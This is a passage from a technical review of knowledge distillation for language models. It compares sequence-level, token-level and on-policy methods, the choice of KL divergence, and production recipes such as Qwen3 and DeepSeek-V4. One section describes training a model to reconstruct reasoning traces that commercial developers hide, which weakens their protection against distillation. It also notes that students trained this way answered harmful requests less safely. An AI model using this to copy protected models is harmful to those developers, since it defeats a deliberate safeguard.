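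Yan and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by choosing which responses to train on. They favoured responses with many sentences that were much more probable under the teacher than under the student, since raising the probability of those sentences is safe. With 50,000 responses sampled at a temperature of 1.0, this raised one AIME score from 83.1% to 85.0% and the other from 76.1% to 79.2%. The method needs the teacher's probability for each token in a response as well as the text, but not the probabilities of alternative tokens.

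### Does the better method depend on difficulty?

In *Sentence-Level or Token-Level?*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2024) proposed a rule for choosing between SeqKD, which they call sentence-level distillation, and matching the teacher's distribution at every token. They expected token-level distillation to do better in "simple" settings and sentence-level distillation in "complex" ones, because a full distribution is a harder target than one sentence. (One bullet in the paper's introduction reverses this, but the rest of the paper is consistent.) They tested this prediction on four translation tasks, varying the difficulty in three ways.

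The first was the size of the student, on the assumption that any task is harder for a smaller student. The table shows the token-level BLEU score minus the sentence-level score, so a negative number means sentence-level distillation did better.

| Task | Teacher's parameters | Students smaller than the teacher | Student of the same size | Students larger than the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 38M | 3M: −0.59; 9M: −0.08 | +1.25 | 111M: +1.53 |
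| English to French | 52M | 7M: −2.31; 12M: −1.06 | +0.39 | 140M: +0.61 |
| English to German | 83M | 28M: −1.28 | −0.28 | 112M: +0.05; 146M: +0.10 |
| Arabic to English | 47M | 13M: −1.55; 24M: −1.50 | +1.03 | 84M: +1.04 |

The trend is clear in all four tasks, although several of the differences are too small to mean much. In this table, token-level distillation did better only when the student was at least as large as its teacher, and sentence-level distillation did better for every smaller student. Distillation usually aims to produce a smaller model. An 18M French student in the next experiment was an exception, scoring 0.61 points higher with token-level distillation despite being about a third of its teacher's size.

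That experiment varied the complexity of the text by adding noise. At the moderate level, Wei and colleagues deleted and substituted 10% of the tokens and swapped nearby tokens with a probability of 50%. At the high level, they raised the swapping probability to 100%. Without noise, token-level distillation scored higher on all four tasks, by 0.05 to 1.25 points. With high noise, sentence-level distillation scored higher on all four, by 0.33 to 1.42 points. In German to English, going from no noise to high noise lowered the token-level score from 36.09 to 32.71 and the sentence-level score from 34.84 to 33.26.

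This is good evidence that SeqKD works better with corrupted data. It is weaker evidence about complexity in the usual sense, because a sentence with scrambled words differs from one with difficult grammar or a rich vocabulary.

For the third test, Wei and colleagues compared beam search with teacher forcing, which gives the student the correct preceding words at every step and so prevents its errors from building up. Token-level distillation led on all four tasks under teacher forcing, by 0.66 to 1.24 points. Under beam search, sentence-level distillation led on three, by 0.28 to 1.06 points. The paper presents Arabic as a fourth task where sentence-level distillation led under beam search, but the reported scores are 32.18 for token-level distillation and 31.15 for sentence-level, so token-level distillation led there under both conditions. Teacher forcing requires the reference translation,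 so it is useful as a diagnostic but cannot be used to translate new text. The other three tasks suggest that having to continue their own text hurts token-level students more than sentence-level ones.

Since it is hard to say in advance how complex a task is, Wei and colleagues also built a hybrid that learns how to weight the two losses:

Loss = g(x) · token-level loss + (1 − g(x)) · sentence-level loss

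The gate g(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the source sentence x. In German-to-English translation, with a stronger teacher than before, the hybrid scored 39.30, compared with 39.15 for token-level distillation alone and 39.01 for sentence-level distillation alone. During training, the gate rose from about 0.72 to 0.85 after 50 epochs (passes through the data), 0.98 after 100 and nearly 1 by the end. Wei and colleagues suggest that the student learns the easier sentence-level target first and then moves on to the harder token-level one.

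The evidence for this is thin, since the gain over token-level distillation is 0.15 points on a single task and the hybrid ends up as almost pure token-level distillation. The gate's movement also has a simpler explanation. If training adjusts the gate to reduce the combined loss, as the formula implies, the gate will drift towards the numerically smaller loss, whether or not the student learns more from it. A fixed schedule that moved from one loss to the other would have been a useful comparison.

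All these results come from translation models with at most 146 million parameters, which translate one sentence at a time. Large language models are many times bigger, start from extensive pre-training and often generate thousands of tokens, so the rule may not apply to them.

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, compared the two kinds of distillation on larger models, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher and a 1.4-billion-parameter student. They mainly studied how much training data the student memorises, so they did not test Wei and colleagues' rule. They counted an example as memorised if the model reproduced its second 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50. With either kind of distillation, the student memorised about 0.07% of a million examples, compared with 0.17% for a student trained without distillation.

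The SeqKD student memorised 50 of the examples that the teacher had memorised and the undistilled student had not, while the token-level student memorised 18. Borkar and colleagues conclude that SeqKD carries the greater privacy risk, though both numbers are tiny. The SeqKD student also did better than the undistilled one on two language benchmarks, scoring 56.7% against 51.9% on LAMBADA and 57.5% against 55.7% on Winogrande. Borkar and colleagues did not report the token-level student's scores on these benchmarks, so their study does not show which method produces the more capable model.

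### What text alone gains and loses

SeqKD's main advantage is that it works with a black-box teacher. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out that many commercial models are black boxes. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to build a language model for statistics, used SeqKD for this reason, generating its training answers through the teacher's API.

SeqKD also works when the teacher and student use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If one model treats "distillation" as a single token and the other as three, their next-token distributions cannot be compared directly. With SeqKD, the student's tokenizer splits the teacher's text into its own tokens. Yan and colleagues' final model, for example, is a Qwen student with an OpenAI teacher. After training on 448,000 examples, it scored 88.5% on the 2024 AIME and 83.3% on the 2025 exam.

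This second advantage is shrinking. *CSD* (2026) matches distributions across tokenizers by comparing a token from one model with the sequence of tokens that spells the same text in the other. In its tests with 1-billion-parameter students, this gave higher average accuracy than distillation from a teacher with the same tokenizer. But the method still needs the teacher's probabilities, so it does not work with a teacher that returns only text.

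SeqKD discards the uncertainty in the teacher's token distributions. *A Little Help Goes a Long Way* (Rawat, Sadhanala et al., 2024) analyses how much these distributions help a model that trains on ordinary text. In its error bounds, giving them more weight reduces the variance of the loss but adds a bias that depends on how far the teacher's distributions are from the true ones. The distributions are therefore most valuable when the teacher is accurate.

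SeqKD also leads to exposure bias, because the teacher writes every prefix the student trains on. Yan and colleagues tried to teach the student to recover from its own mistakes, using only text. They had the student answer training questions, picked answers that differed greatly from the teacher's, cut each one off at a random point and had the teacher continue it. Adding 7,700 of these examples left the 2024 AIME score at 83.3% and moved the 2025 score from 74.2% to 74.8%, well within the noise. When they trained only on the teacher's continuations and left out the student's part, the scores fell to 80.8% and 72.3%.

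### Teachers that hide their reasoning

A teacher that returns text may still omit the most useful part. Reasoning models write out their working, known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give a final response. Early work on distilling reasoning trained students to imitate both, according to Fang and colleagues. Because traces can be wordy or wrong, some later methods give more weight to the most informative steps. But the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini typically show only the final response or a short summary, in part to stop others from distilling their models.

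In November 2026, Shen, Fu and colleagues worked around this in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* by training a separate 4-billion-parameter model to write a plausible trace from the question and the final response. They collected real traces and responses from the DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen model families, which reveal both, and had other models write alternative traces for the same questions and responses. They then used DPO to train the 4-billion-parameter model to prefer the real trace to the alternatives. The two traces in each pair share the same question and response, so the model has to learn what kind of reasoning tends to accompany a particular response.

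Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student on 5,000 questions with DeepSeek's responses and the reconstructed traces. Training raised the student's score from 27.2% to 57.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 15.0% to 33.2% on the harder MATH-500. Training with DeepSeek's real traces instead of the reconstructed ones raised the scores to only 49.3% and 23.0%.

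The method also worked with MiMo, a model family that the reconstruction model had not seen in training. Reconstructed MiMo traces did worse than real ones on GSM8K (49.6% against 54.0%) but better on MATH-500 (22.6% against 18.6%). With GPT-5.6-Luna, whose traces are hidden, reconstructed traces raised the student's scores by 8.9 and 6.4 points compared with training on the final responses alone.

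Reconstructed traces can teach better than real ones, and most of the advantage seems to come from training the reconstruction model with DPO, a form of preference training. When Shen and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the real traces by ordinary fine-tuning instead, its reconstructions gave student scores of 48.7% and 19.6%, slightly below those from DeepSeek's own traces. A small student may also learn more easily from a small model's writing, but this can't be the whole explanation, since the fine-tuned model was the same size.

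One weakness of these results is that each score comes from a single run. Another is that some of the gains on multiple-choice tests may reflect better formatting. The students scored at most about 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, where guessing would give 25%. Many of their answers were probably not in a form that the scoring program could read. For three of the four teachers, students trained on reconstructed traces also gave a lower share of safe responses to harmful requests than students trained on real traces, and the fourth was a tie.

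Shen and colleagues also stress that the reconstructed traces are not the teacher's actual reasoning. They had a judge model compare a teacher's real trace with two reconstructions, one based on that teacher's response and the other on another model's response with the same answer. The judge picked the first as closer 57% to 65% of the time, and a second judge did so 55% to 58% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The resemblance is therefore modest, but the students still improved, which suggests that hiding the trace gives a model's developer only limited protection against distillation.

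## Matching the teacher's distribution at each token

SeqKD gives the student one token to copy at each position, after a prefix that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities at each position. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general version of this method called generalized knowledge distillation (GKD). An earlier method, ImitKD, trained on a mix of the student's text and a fixed dataset, but not on the student's text alone.

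### The training loop

One step of GKD works as follows:

1. With probability λ, the student writes responses to a batch of prompts. Otherwise, the step uses prompts and responses from a fixed dataset.
2. The teacher reads each response and computes its next-token distribution at every position.
3. The training software computes a divergence between the two models' distributions at each position and averages it over the response.
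4. The student's parameters move to reduce that average, with the text treated as fixed data.

The next step starts from the updated student, so the text changes as the student improves. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary supervised distillation, and setting it to 1 makes training fully on-policy. The developer can choose any divergence. Step 4 makes this a token-level method, as defined earlier.

The teacher only scores the student's responses, so it takes up a small share of the training time. A model can score a finished response in a single pass, whereas generating 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential passes. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a training step with one 4-billion-parameter teacher took 868 seconds. A variant that ran three frozen models instead took 1,043 seconds, only 20% longer, because the student's generation took most of the time.

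The loop needs a student that can already write passable answers, since the teacher's probabilities mean little on gibberish. Agarwal and colleagues therefore started with students that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. Their teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million to 800 million. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy training produced 2.1 times the gain of standard distillation methods in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic. In summarisation, the smallest student did better after on-policy training on 5% of the articles, without any human summaries, than after supervised distillation on the entire dataset.

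They also varied λ on GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems. Accuracy generally rose with the share of text that came from the student, once that share reached a quarter. These models are tiny by current standards, and the larger tests described below came two years later.

### One token, K tokens or the whole vocabulary

GKD as first described compares complete distributions. Many later systems use much less of the teacher's information, mainly to save memory.

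The version that takes the least compute is sampled-token distillation, which Lu used. At each position, the teacher returns only the log-probability of the token the student wrote. The training software turns this into the log-ratio score described earlier and uses it in a standard reinforcement learning update. Reinforcement learning software often already penalises a model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, so replacing that copy with the teacher can take one line of code.

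The score has to be used as a reward rather than differentiated as a loss. The sampled-token loss is ln(q/p), where q is the student's probability for the chosen token and p is the teacher's. Since p does not depend on the student's parameters, it disappears from the derivative. The remaining gradient would lower the probability of whichever token the student picked, regardless of the teacher, and it averages to zero over many samples. A policy gradient avoids this by multiplying the gradient of the token's log-probability by the score, so the teacher's probability still affects the update. Zhang notes that verl, an open-source training framework, has separate settings for choosing between reward and loss and for choosing the divergence.

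Top-K matching compares the two models on a short list of K tokens at each position. Patiño, Rasul and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL*, describe the usual rule for choosing the list. Forward KL averages under the teacher, so it uses the teacher's K most likely tokens, and reverse KL averages under the student, so it uses the student's. Full-vocabulary matching compares every token. The storage needed for one 1,000-token response, with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per number, is roughly:

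| Teacher information | Log-probabilities | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | 1,000 | 2 kilobytes |
| Top 64 tokens | 64,000 | 128 kilobytes, plus the tokens' identities |
| Full vocabulary | 150 million | 300 megabytes |

Reasoning models write much longer responses. At 32,000 tokens, a single response would need 4.8 billion log-probabilities, or almost 10 gigabytes, and a training step uses hundreds of responses.

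In the earlier example, the teacher's probabilities were (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the student's were (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the full reverse KL was 0.120. With K = 2 and the teacher's list, each model's probabilities for the first two tokens must be rescaled to add up to 1. This gives (0.67, 0.33) for the teacher and (0.89, 0.11) for the student, so the reverse KL is 0.134.

After rescaling, the loss doesn't measure how much total probability the student gives to tokens outside the top K. A student with probabilities of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) would also rescale to (0.67, 0.33), so its top-2 loss would be zero even though it produces the third token four times as often as the teacher. With K = 1, both lists rescale to a single token with probability 1, so the loss is zero for any student.

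The sampled-token update is correct on average but noisy. The top-K update is less noisy, but it is biased because it ignores tokens outside the top K. The full-vocabulary update has neither problem at a given prefix, but it needs more memory.

### Comparisons with supervised training and reinforcement learning

In October 2025, Lu, of the AI company Thinking Machines, tested sampled-token distillation on mathematics. The student, Qwen3-8B-Base, had first trained on the reasoning model QwQ-32B's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought its score on the 2024 AIME to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using 77,000 prompts with four responses each, raised the score to 70%. Lu estimated that supervised training would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach the same score.

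On-policy distillation took about 1.7 × 10^20 arithmetic operations, split almost evenly between teacher and student. Continuing the supervised training would have taken 1.5 × 10^21 for the student, plus 3.4 × 10^21 for the teacher to generate the answers. On-policy distillation therefore needs about a ninth of the computation if the answers are already public, and about a thirtieth if the teacher has to generate them.

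These ratios probably overstate the saving. The 2-million figure is extrapolated from a trend line, not measured. The totals also appear to leave out the first 400,000 answers, which both routes need. For a developer who doesn't already have those answers, the thirtyfold saving would shrink to about 4.4-fold. On the other hand, Lu counted the teacher's work as that of a 32-billion-parameter model, although the actual teacher had 8 billion.

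To compare distillation with reinforcement learning, Lu trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with rewards for correct answers, then used the resulting model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. Distillation reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 gradient steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Distillation also used shorter responses and smaller batches, so in total it took 50 to 100 times less compute. But it depended on the earlier reinforcement learning run to produce the teacher. The experiment shows that a student can copy a skill with far less compute than another model needed to discover it.

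Distillation also needs few prompts. Lu repeated the experiment with a single calculus problem, which the student answered 256 times in each of 20 steps. The student roughly matched the teacher's AIME score. Reinforcement learning on one problem tends to make a model memorise the answer, but distillation gives the student different corrections at thousands of positions in every response.

In a last experiment, Lu used distillation to restore an ability that fine-tuning had weakened. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of 70% company documents and 30% chat raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Lu then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B into the fine-tuned model, using general chat prompts. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%.

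Lu's work took its inspiration from an experiment that Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. The Qwen team makes its smaller models in two phases. The student first trains on responses written by larger Qwen3 models, then writes its own and learns to match the teacher's logits on them. To test the second phase, the team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished the first and continued its training in two ways, on mathematics and coding prompts only:

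| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first phase | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| + reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| + on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better on every test, including coding and graduate-level science, and used a tenth of the computing time. The AIME scores average 64 attempts at each problem, so gaps of 7 and 10 points are unlikely to be noise. As in Lu's experiment, however, the 1,800 hours cannot include training the teacher, which had itself been through reinforcement learning. A developer without a stronger model cannot use this method.

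The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also argues that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve. With distillation, the share of problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on one AIME exam and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the other, while reinforcement learning left both shares unchanged. Each exam has 30 problems, so each increase is one additional problem, which is very little evidence.

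### Production models since 2025

*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for the smaller models in a family that handles both images and text. In 2026, developers also began using on-policy distillation to combine several specialist models of similar size into one.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the most detailed example. DeepSeek first trains separate experts for different domains, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A single student then writes responses and minimises a weighted sum of its reverse KLs from the experts:

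Loss = Σ wᵢ · KL(student, expert i)

DeepSeek's engineers rejected the sampled-token version, reasoning that complete distributions give more stable gradients and transfer the teachers' knowledge more faithfully. According to *How open models actually learn new abilities in 2026*, a survey by the computing vendor VESSL AI, DeepSeek used more than ten teachers, and distillation replaced a stage in which its earlier models had learned all domains together by reinforcement learning.

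Storing full distributions from ten teachers would be impractical, so DeepSeek saves only the hidden states, the internal vectors that a language model's last layer turns into one logit per vocabulary token. It recomputes the logits when the student needs them. If the hidden state had 5,000 numbers and the vocabulary 150,000 tokens, this would cut storage by a factor of 30. Zhang adds that DeepSeek sorts the training samples by teacher, so the software loads each teacher's last layer only once per batch.

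*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) also matches the full vocabulary, using five teachers that specialise in different kinds of text and image tasks. Its software computes logits only for tokens the student generated, and processes the vocabulary in pieces. It keeps the teachers in CPU memory and moves them onto the GPUs one domain at a time.

Other companies chose signals that take less compute. VESSL AI reports that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, although Fu and colleagues list it among the sampled-token systems. Zhipu's GLM-5 uses checkpoints from its own earlier training stages as teachers to recover skills that later stages eroded, much as in Lu's company assistant. Kuaishou's Keye-VL-2.0 has 13 specialist teachers and sends each response to the one that covers its subject.

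These reports show that on-policy distillation works at the largest scale with all three amounts of information. They are weaker evidence about which amount is best, because each company's choice also depended on what its engineers could feasibly build. Controlled comparisons on smaller models are more useful for answering that question.

### How a single token's score can mislead

Fu and colleagues, whose variance bounds appeared earlier, also found three problems with sampled-token distillation when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics in March 2026. The teacher was OpenThinker3-7B, a model of the same size that had been fine-tuned on long reasoning.

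The first is that most tokens receive a negative score, largely because a student tends to pick tokens to which it assigns a high probability, often higher than the teacher's. In the example above, the score is negative 80% of the time, zero 10% of the time and positive 10% of the time. The few tokens with positive scores therefore have a large influence on training, and Fu and colleagues found that these can be filler words or short continuations that contribute little to solving the problem. Subtracting the average score at each prefix, as Oh and colleagues do, would bring the average to zero, but the update would still depend on one token.

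The second problem is that the teacher's probabilities become a poor guide once the student's response drifts away from text the teacher would write. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the student got stuck repeating the same text. The teacher gave the repeated tokens high probability too, because repetition in a language model's context makes further repetition more likely. Each repeated token therefore scored well, although the response as a whole was useless. The gaps between the two models' log-probabilities also grew more extreme later in the response, which suggests that the teacher's signal gets noisier as the student drifts further.

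A milder case in Lu's work helps explain this. A student answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan by doing arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher, which could solve the problem, gave low probability to the tokens that began each wrong turn. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from the reasoning before it. This is the feedback a student needs, but a repetition loop may contain only one wrong turn, followed by thousands of tokens that score well.

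The third problem is tokenizer mismatch, which can affect even the marker that opens a model's reasoning. If the student writes the marker's opening bracket as a separate token, but the teacher normally uses a token that joins the bracket to the letters after it, the teacher gives the lone bracket a very low probability. The student then receives a heavy penalty for text that the teacher would also have written.

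Fu and colleagues' remedy has several parts. The loss is the reverse KL over the teacher's top K tokens, with both models' probabilities rescaled as in the example above. The student writes its responses with top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens, so that it strays less often into prefixes the teacher would find strange. The software can also mask the problematic special tokens, which means leaving them out of the loss. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench):

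| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 28.2 |
| Sampled token | 36.4 |
| Sampled token, with masking | 40.7 |
| Teacher's top K | 41.7 |
| Teacher's top K, with masking | 41.5 |
| Teacher | 56.0 |

Masking alone accounts for 4.3 points of the 5.3-point gap between ordinary sampled-token distillation and the best top-K result. Much of the apparent weakness of sampled-token distillation was therefore a tokenizer problem. However, the gain from masking is less certain than it looks, because the scores come from one attempt per problem and 3.3 of the 4.3 points come from the 2024 AIME, where the masked version solved five more problems out of 30.

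A more reliable comparison uses 32 attempts at each problem on the 2024 AIME. Sampled-token distillation scored 20.4% without top-p sampling and 21.6% with it, while top-K matching scored 17.7% and 23.6%. The extra information from the teacher in top-K matching helped only when top-p sampling kept the student's text close to what the teacher could evaluate. Training collapsed without the rescaling step and was unstable when K was very small.

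The top-K method had a larger advantage when training alternated between mathematics and ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. The mathematics average rose from 34.8 with the sampled token to 41.7, and success at the game rose from 90.6% to 95.3%. But adding the student's chosen token to the teacher's top K lowered the mathematics average to 26.9, below the untrained student's 28.2, although the same change had slightly improved the result when training covered mathematics alone. Fu and colleagues do not have a firm explanation and call this comparison preliminary. All the students remained about 14 points or more behind the teacher, so the choice of token-level signal was not the main limit on their performance.

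### Teachers with a different tokenizer

Masking a few special tokens is enough when two tokenizers are nearly the same, but mismatches may affect most positions when the tokenizers come from different model families. *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) handles this by comparing the models only where their tokens coincide. It converts the student's response to plain text, splits it again with the teacher's tokenizer, and pairs the student and teacher tokens that start and end at the same characters.

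Suppose the student's tokenizer splits "distillation works" into "distill", "ation" and " works", while the teacher's splits it into "dist", "illation" and " works". Only " works" matches, so only that token receives a score from the teacher. The software sets the scores of the student's other two tokens to zero, because there is no unique way to divide the teacher's probability for "illation" between them. This discards some of the teacher's information, which CSD, the method from the previous section that compares a token with a sequence of tokens, is designed to keep. Scoring only the matching tokens is simple, though, because it needs only the log-probabilities of tokens that appear in the response.

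He and colleagues used SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter model that can reason for more than 100,000 tokens, to teach several families of students to write mathematical proofs. Their first attempts failed. The teacher tended to reason at length, so it gave low probability to the tokens that end a train of thought or a response, and the students learned not to stop. The students' responses grew until they hit the length limit, and many became repetitive.

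Leaving the ending tokens out of the loss slowed this growth but did not stop it. Penalising the student for moving too far from its starting point reduced the share of cut-off responses to almost zero. With both measures, the score of one student, Intern-S2-Preview, rose from 34.0 to 55.2 on ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems graded by a judge model. The training set had only about 4,500 problems, and the students did no supervised training on the teacher's proofs. Students with different tokenizers, such as GLM-4.7 and Gemma-4, also improved, so partial matching can transfer a skill even when some tokens get no signal.

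### When forward KL learns faster, and when reverse KL does better

A developer who has the teacher's distribution must still choose a divergence. The usual labels, mode-covering for forward KL and mode-seeking for reverse KL, describe where training ends up. In November 2026, Strauss and colleagues examined how quickly it gets there, by working out how much each divergence changes a token's logit. At a given prefix, a gradient step changes the logit of token v in proportion to:

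Forward KL: p(v) − q(v)

Reverse KL: q(v) · [ln(p(v)/q(v)) + reverse KL at this prefix]

For the student with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), forward KL changes the three logits by −0.20, +0.20 and 0, and reverse KL changes them by −0.13, +0.12 and +0.01. The two updates are similar because the student already gives the second token a reasonable probability.

Now suppose the student gives the second token a probability of only 0.001, with 0.899 for the first and 0.1 for the third. The teacher still gives the second token 0.3. Forward KL raises that token's logit by 0.299. In the reverse KL formula, the term in brackets is about 6.1, but it is multiplied by the student's probability of 0.001, so the logit rises by only 0.006, about 50 times less. If the student's probability were 0.00001, the change would be about 2,800 times smaller than with forward KL. As the probability approaches zero,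 the logarithm in the brackets grows too slowly to make up for multiplying by that probability.

Computing reverse KL over the full vocabulary still gives only a small push to tokens to which the student assigns low probability. The sampled-token update has the same average as the full-vocabulary update, but with added noise. A student that gives a token a probability of 0.001 samples it about once in 1,000 visits to that prefix. The full-vocabulary update spreads the same small push evenly over all the visits.

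The Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same problem, because its update also carries the factor q(v). A plain average of forward and reverse KL does not, because the forward term still raises the token's probability. Strauss and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to learn an unlikely token grows only with the logarithm of 1/q under forward KL or the average. Under reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon, it grows at least as fast as a power of 1/q, apart from a logarithmic factor. However, that power depends on the vocabulary size and is only about 0.08 for 150,000 tokens, so for a real model the theorem guarantees a noticeable gap only for extraordinarily unlikely tokens. The theorem also assumes that training can adjust each logit separately. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the practical effect.

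To test the prediction on material the student could not already know, Strauss and colleagues collected 96 functions and other interfaces from 14 public Python libraries, all released between October 2024 and April 2025. They had language models write five short programs for each. Every program stopped just before the name of the new function and included a comment explaining what the code should do. The student was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, released in September 2024, and the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with extra training on the new functions.

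On some prompts, the student initially gave the first token of the correct function name a probability of 0.001 or less. When trained with forward KL, or an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL, the student soon named the correct function on these prompts as often as the teacher did. It learned much more slowly with reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon. All four losses used the full vocabulary, so the difference did not come from failing to sample the right token. These results measure how fast the student learned the names on the training prompts and don't show how well it could use the functions in new programs.

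Lu's and Qwen's recipes both include a supervised phase before on-policy distillation. One reason for this phase is that supervised training on the teacher's text, a form of forward KL, can raise the probability of tokens that the student would almost never choose. Lu makes the same point, noting that reverse KL works within the set of tokens the student can already produce.

Reverse KL can be the better choice when the student already has the necessary knowledge, as it does in many applications. Strauss and colleagues trained students with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using Qwen3 teachers with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Before this training, the students could solve 13.0% and 23.3% of the test problems. Reverse KL roughly matched or outperformed forward KL with every teacher, and its advantage grew with the teacher's size. Students trained with forward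 KL became less accurate as the teacher got larger.

The tokens that gained most under reverse KL were mostly ones the student already considered likely, whereas many of those that gained most under forward KL had been unlikely at first, especially with the largest teacher. Strauss and colleagues suggest that reverse KL favours the teacher's methods that a small student can carry out, while forward KL pushes it to begin lines of reasoning it cannot finish. If so, the factor q(v), which slows the learning of new facts, would also protect the student from this problem.

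This fits some of the older results, though not all. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the best divergence depended on the task. Reverse KL was much better than forward KL for training a student to follow many kinds of instructions, but forward KL did well on arithmetic, where one might expect a small student to struggle. Their models and training data were very different, so this does not refute the explanation, but it means a developer should test both directions.

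The size of the teacher can matter even when the divergence stays the same. Patiño and colleagues distilled two Qwen3 teachers, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, each into a 4-billion-parameter student. The larger teacher scored almost 10 points higher on the 2025 AIME, but the two students finished at nearly the same level after gaining more than 39 points. The larger teacher's student also lost about 10% on graduate-level science questions after step 40, while the other student's score stayed roughly stable. Patiño and colleagues suspect the gap in ability was too wide for such a small student.

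## Matching the teacher over whole responses the student wrote

Most of the on-policy systems described so far use token-level updates. Early work on distilling large language models instead minimised the reverse KL over whole responses, so the correction to each token also depended on the tokens after it. This objective has a noisy gradient estimate and another problem that would remain even with an exact gradient.

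### The log-ratio as a reward

Minimising reverse KL over whole responses is the same as maximising the average of this reward over the responses the student writes:

Reward(y) = ln p(y) − ln q(y)

Here p(y) is the teacher's probability for the response and q(y) is the student's. Training uses the policy gradient described earlier, with this log-ratio as the score for the whole response. As in sampled-token distillation, the software treats the score as a constant when computing the gradient.

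The two-token example from earlier has only four possible responses, so we can list all the rewards:

| Response | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 0.09 | −1.02 | −0.26 |
| AB | 0.25 | 0.81 | +1.18 | +1.94 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0.05 | −1.61 | −0.84 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0.05 | −1.61 | −0.84 |

The average reward is −0.766, which is the negative of the reverse KL calculated earlier. Training raises the probability of AB and lowers that of the other three.

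Unlike a mark for a correct answer, this reward changes as the student does. Once the student writes AB 81% of the time, the reward for AB is zero, and when the two models match, the reward for every response is zero. The −ln q(y) term stops the student from writing AB even more often. If the reward were ln p(y) alone, the best strategy would be to write AB every time.

### MiniLLM and its stabilising devices

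In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) applied this objective to large language models. They argued that an open-ended prompt has more good answers than a small student can represent, so they chose reverse KL for its mode-seeking behaviour.

Training with the plain policy gradient lowered the reverse KL, but the students learned to write repeated phrases, very short responses or meaningless strings to which the teacher gave high probability. Gu and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising a reward without doing the task it was meant to measure.

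Some of these bad students do have a lower reverse KL than sensible ones. Suppose a teacher returns an empty response 1% of the time. A student that writes sensible 200-token answers, but whose next-token distributions differ from the teacher's by an average reverse KL of 0.05, has a total reverse KL of 200 × 0.05 = 10. A student that always returned an empty response would have a reverse KL of only ln(1/0.01) = 4.6. A perfect copy of the teacher would have a reverse KL of zero, but a student that is still far from one can lower its reverse KL by always returning an empty response.

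Gu and colleagues made three changes to prevent this, the most important being length normalisation. Each token's update depends on the sum of the later log-ratios. That sum tends to be more negative in longer responses, which pushes the student to stop early, so Gu and colleagues divided it by roughly the number of tokens remaining. If 200 tokens remain and their log-ratios average −0.05, their sum is −10, and dividing by 200 gives −0.05.

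To discourage repetition, Gu and colleagues sampled each token of the training text from a mixture of the teacher's distribution (weight 0.2) and the student's (weight 0.8). If the student gives a repeated token a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the mixture gives it 0.8. Because the text no longer comes from the student alone, each update has to be corrected using the student's probability divided by the mixture's. An exact correction would multiply these ratios over all the tokens so far, but the product is very noisy. They used only the current token's ratio (0.9/0.8 = 1.125 here), which reduces the noise but introduces some bias.

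The remaining technique, single-step decomposition, reduces noise by separating the current token's log-ratio from the later ones and averaging it over the whole vocabulary, instead of relying on the token the student picked.

To see how much each device mattered, Gu and colleagues removed them one at a time while distilling a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model into a student with 125 million parameters. The scores are Rouge-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the student's answer:

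| Version | Rouge-L |
|---|---|
| All three devices | 24.6 |
| Without single-step decomposition | 23.7 |
| Without teacher-mixed sampling | 20.4 |
| Without length normalisation | 14.7 |

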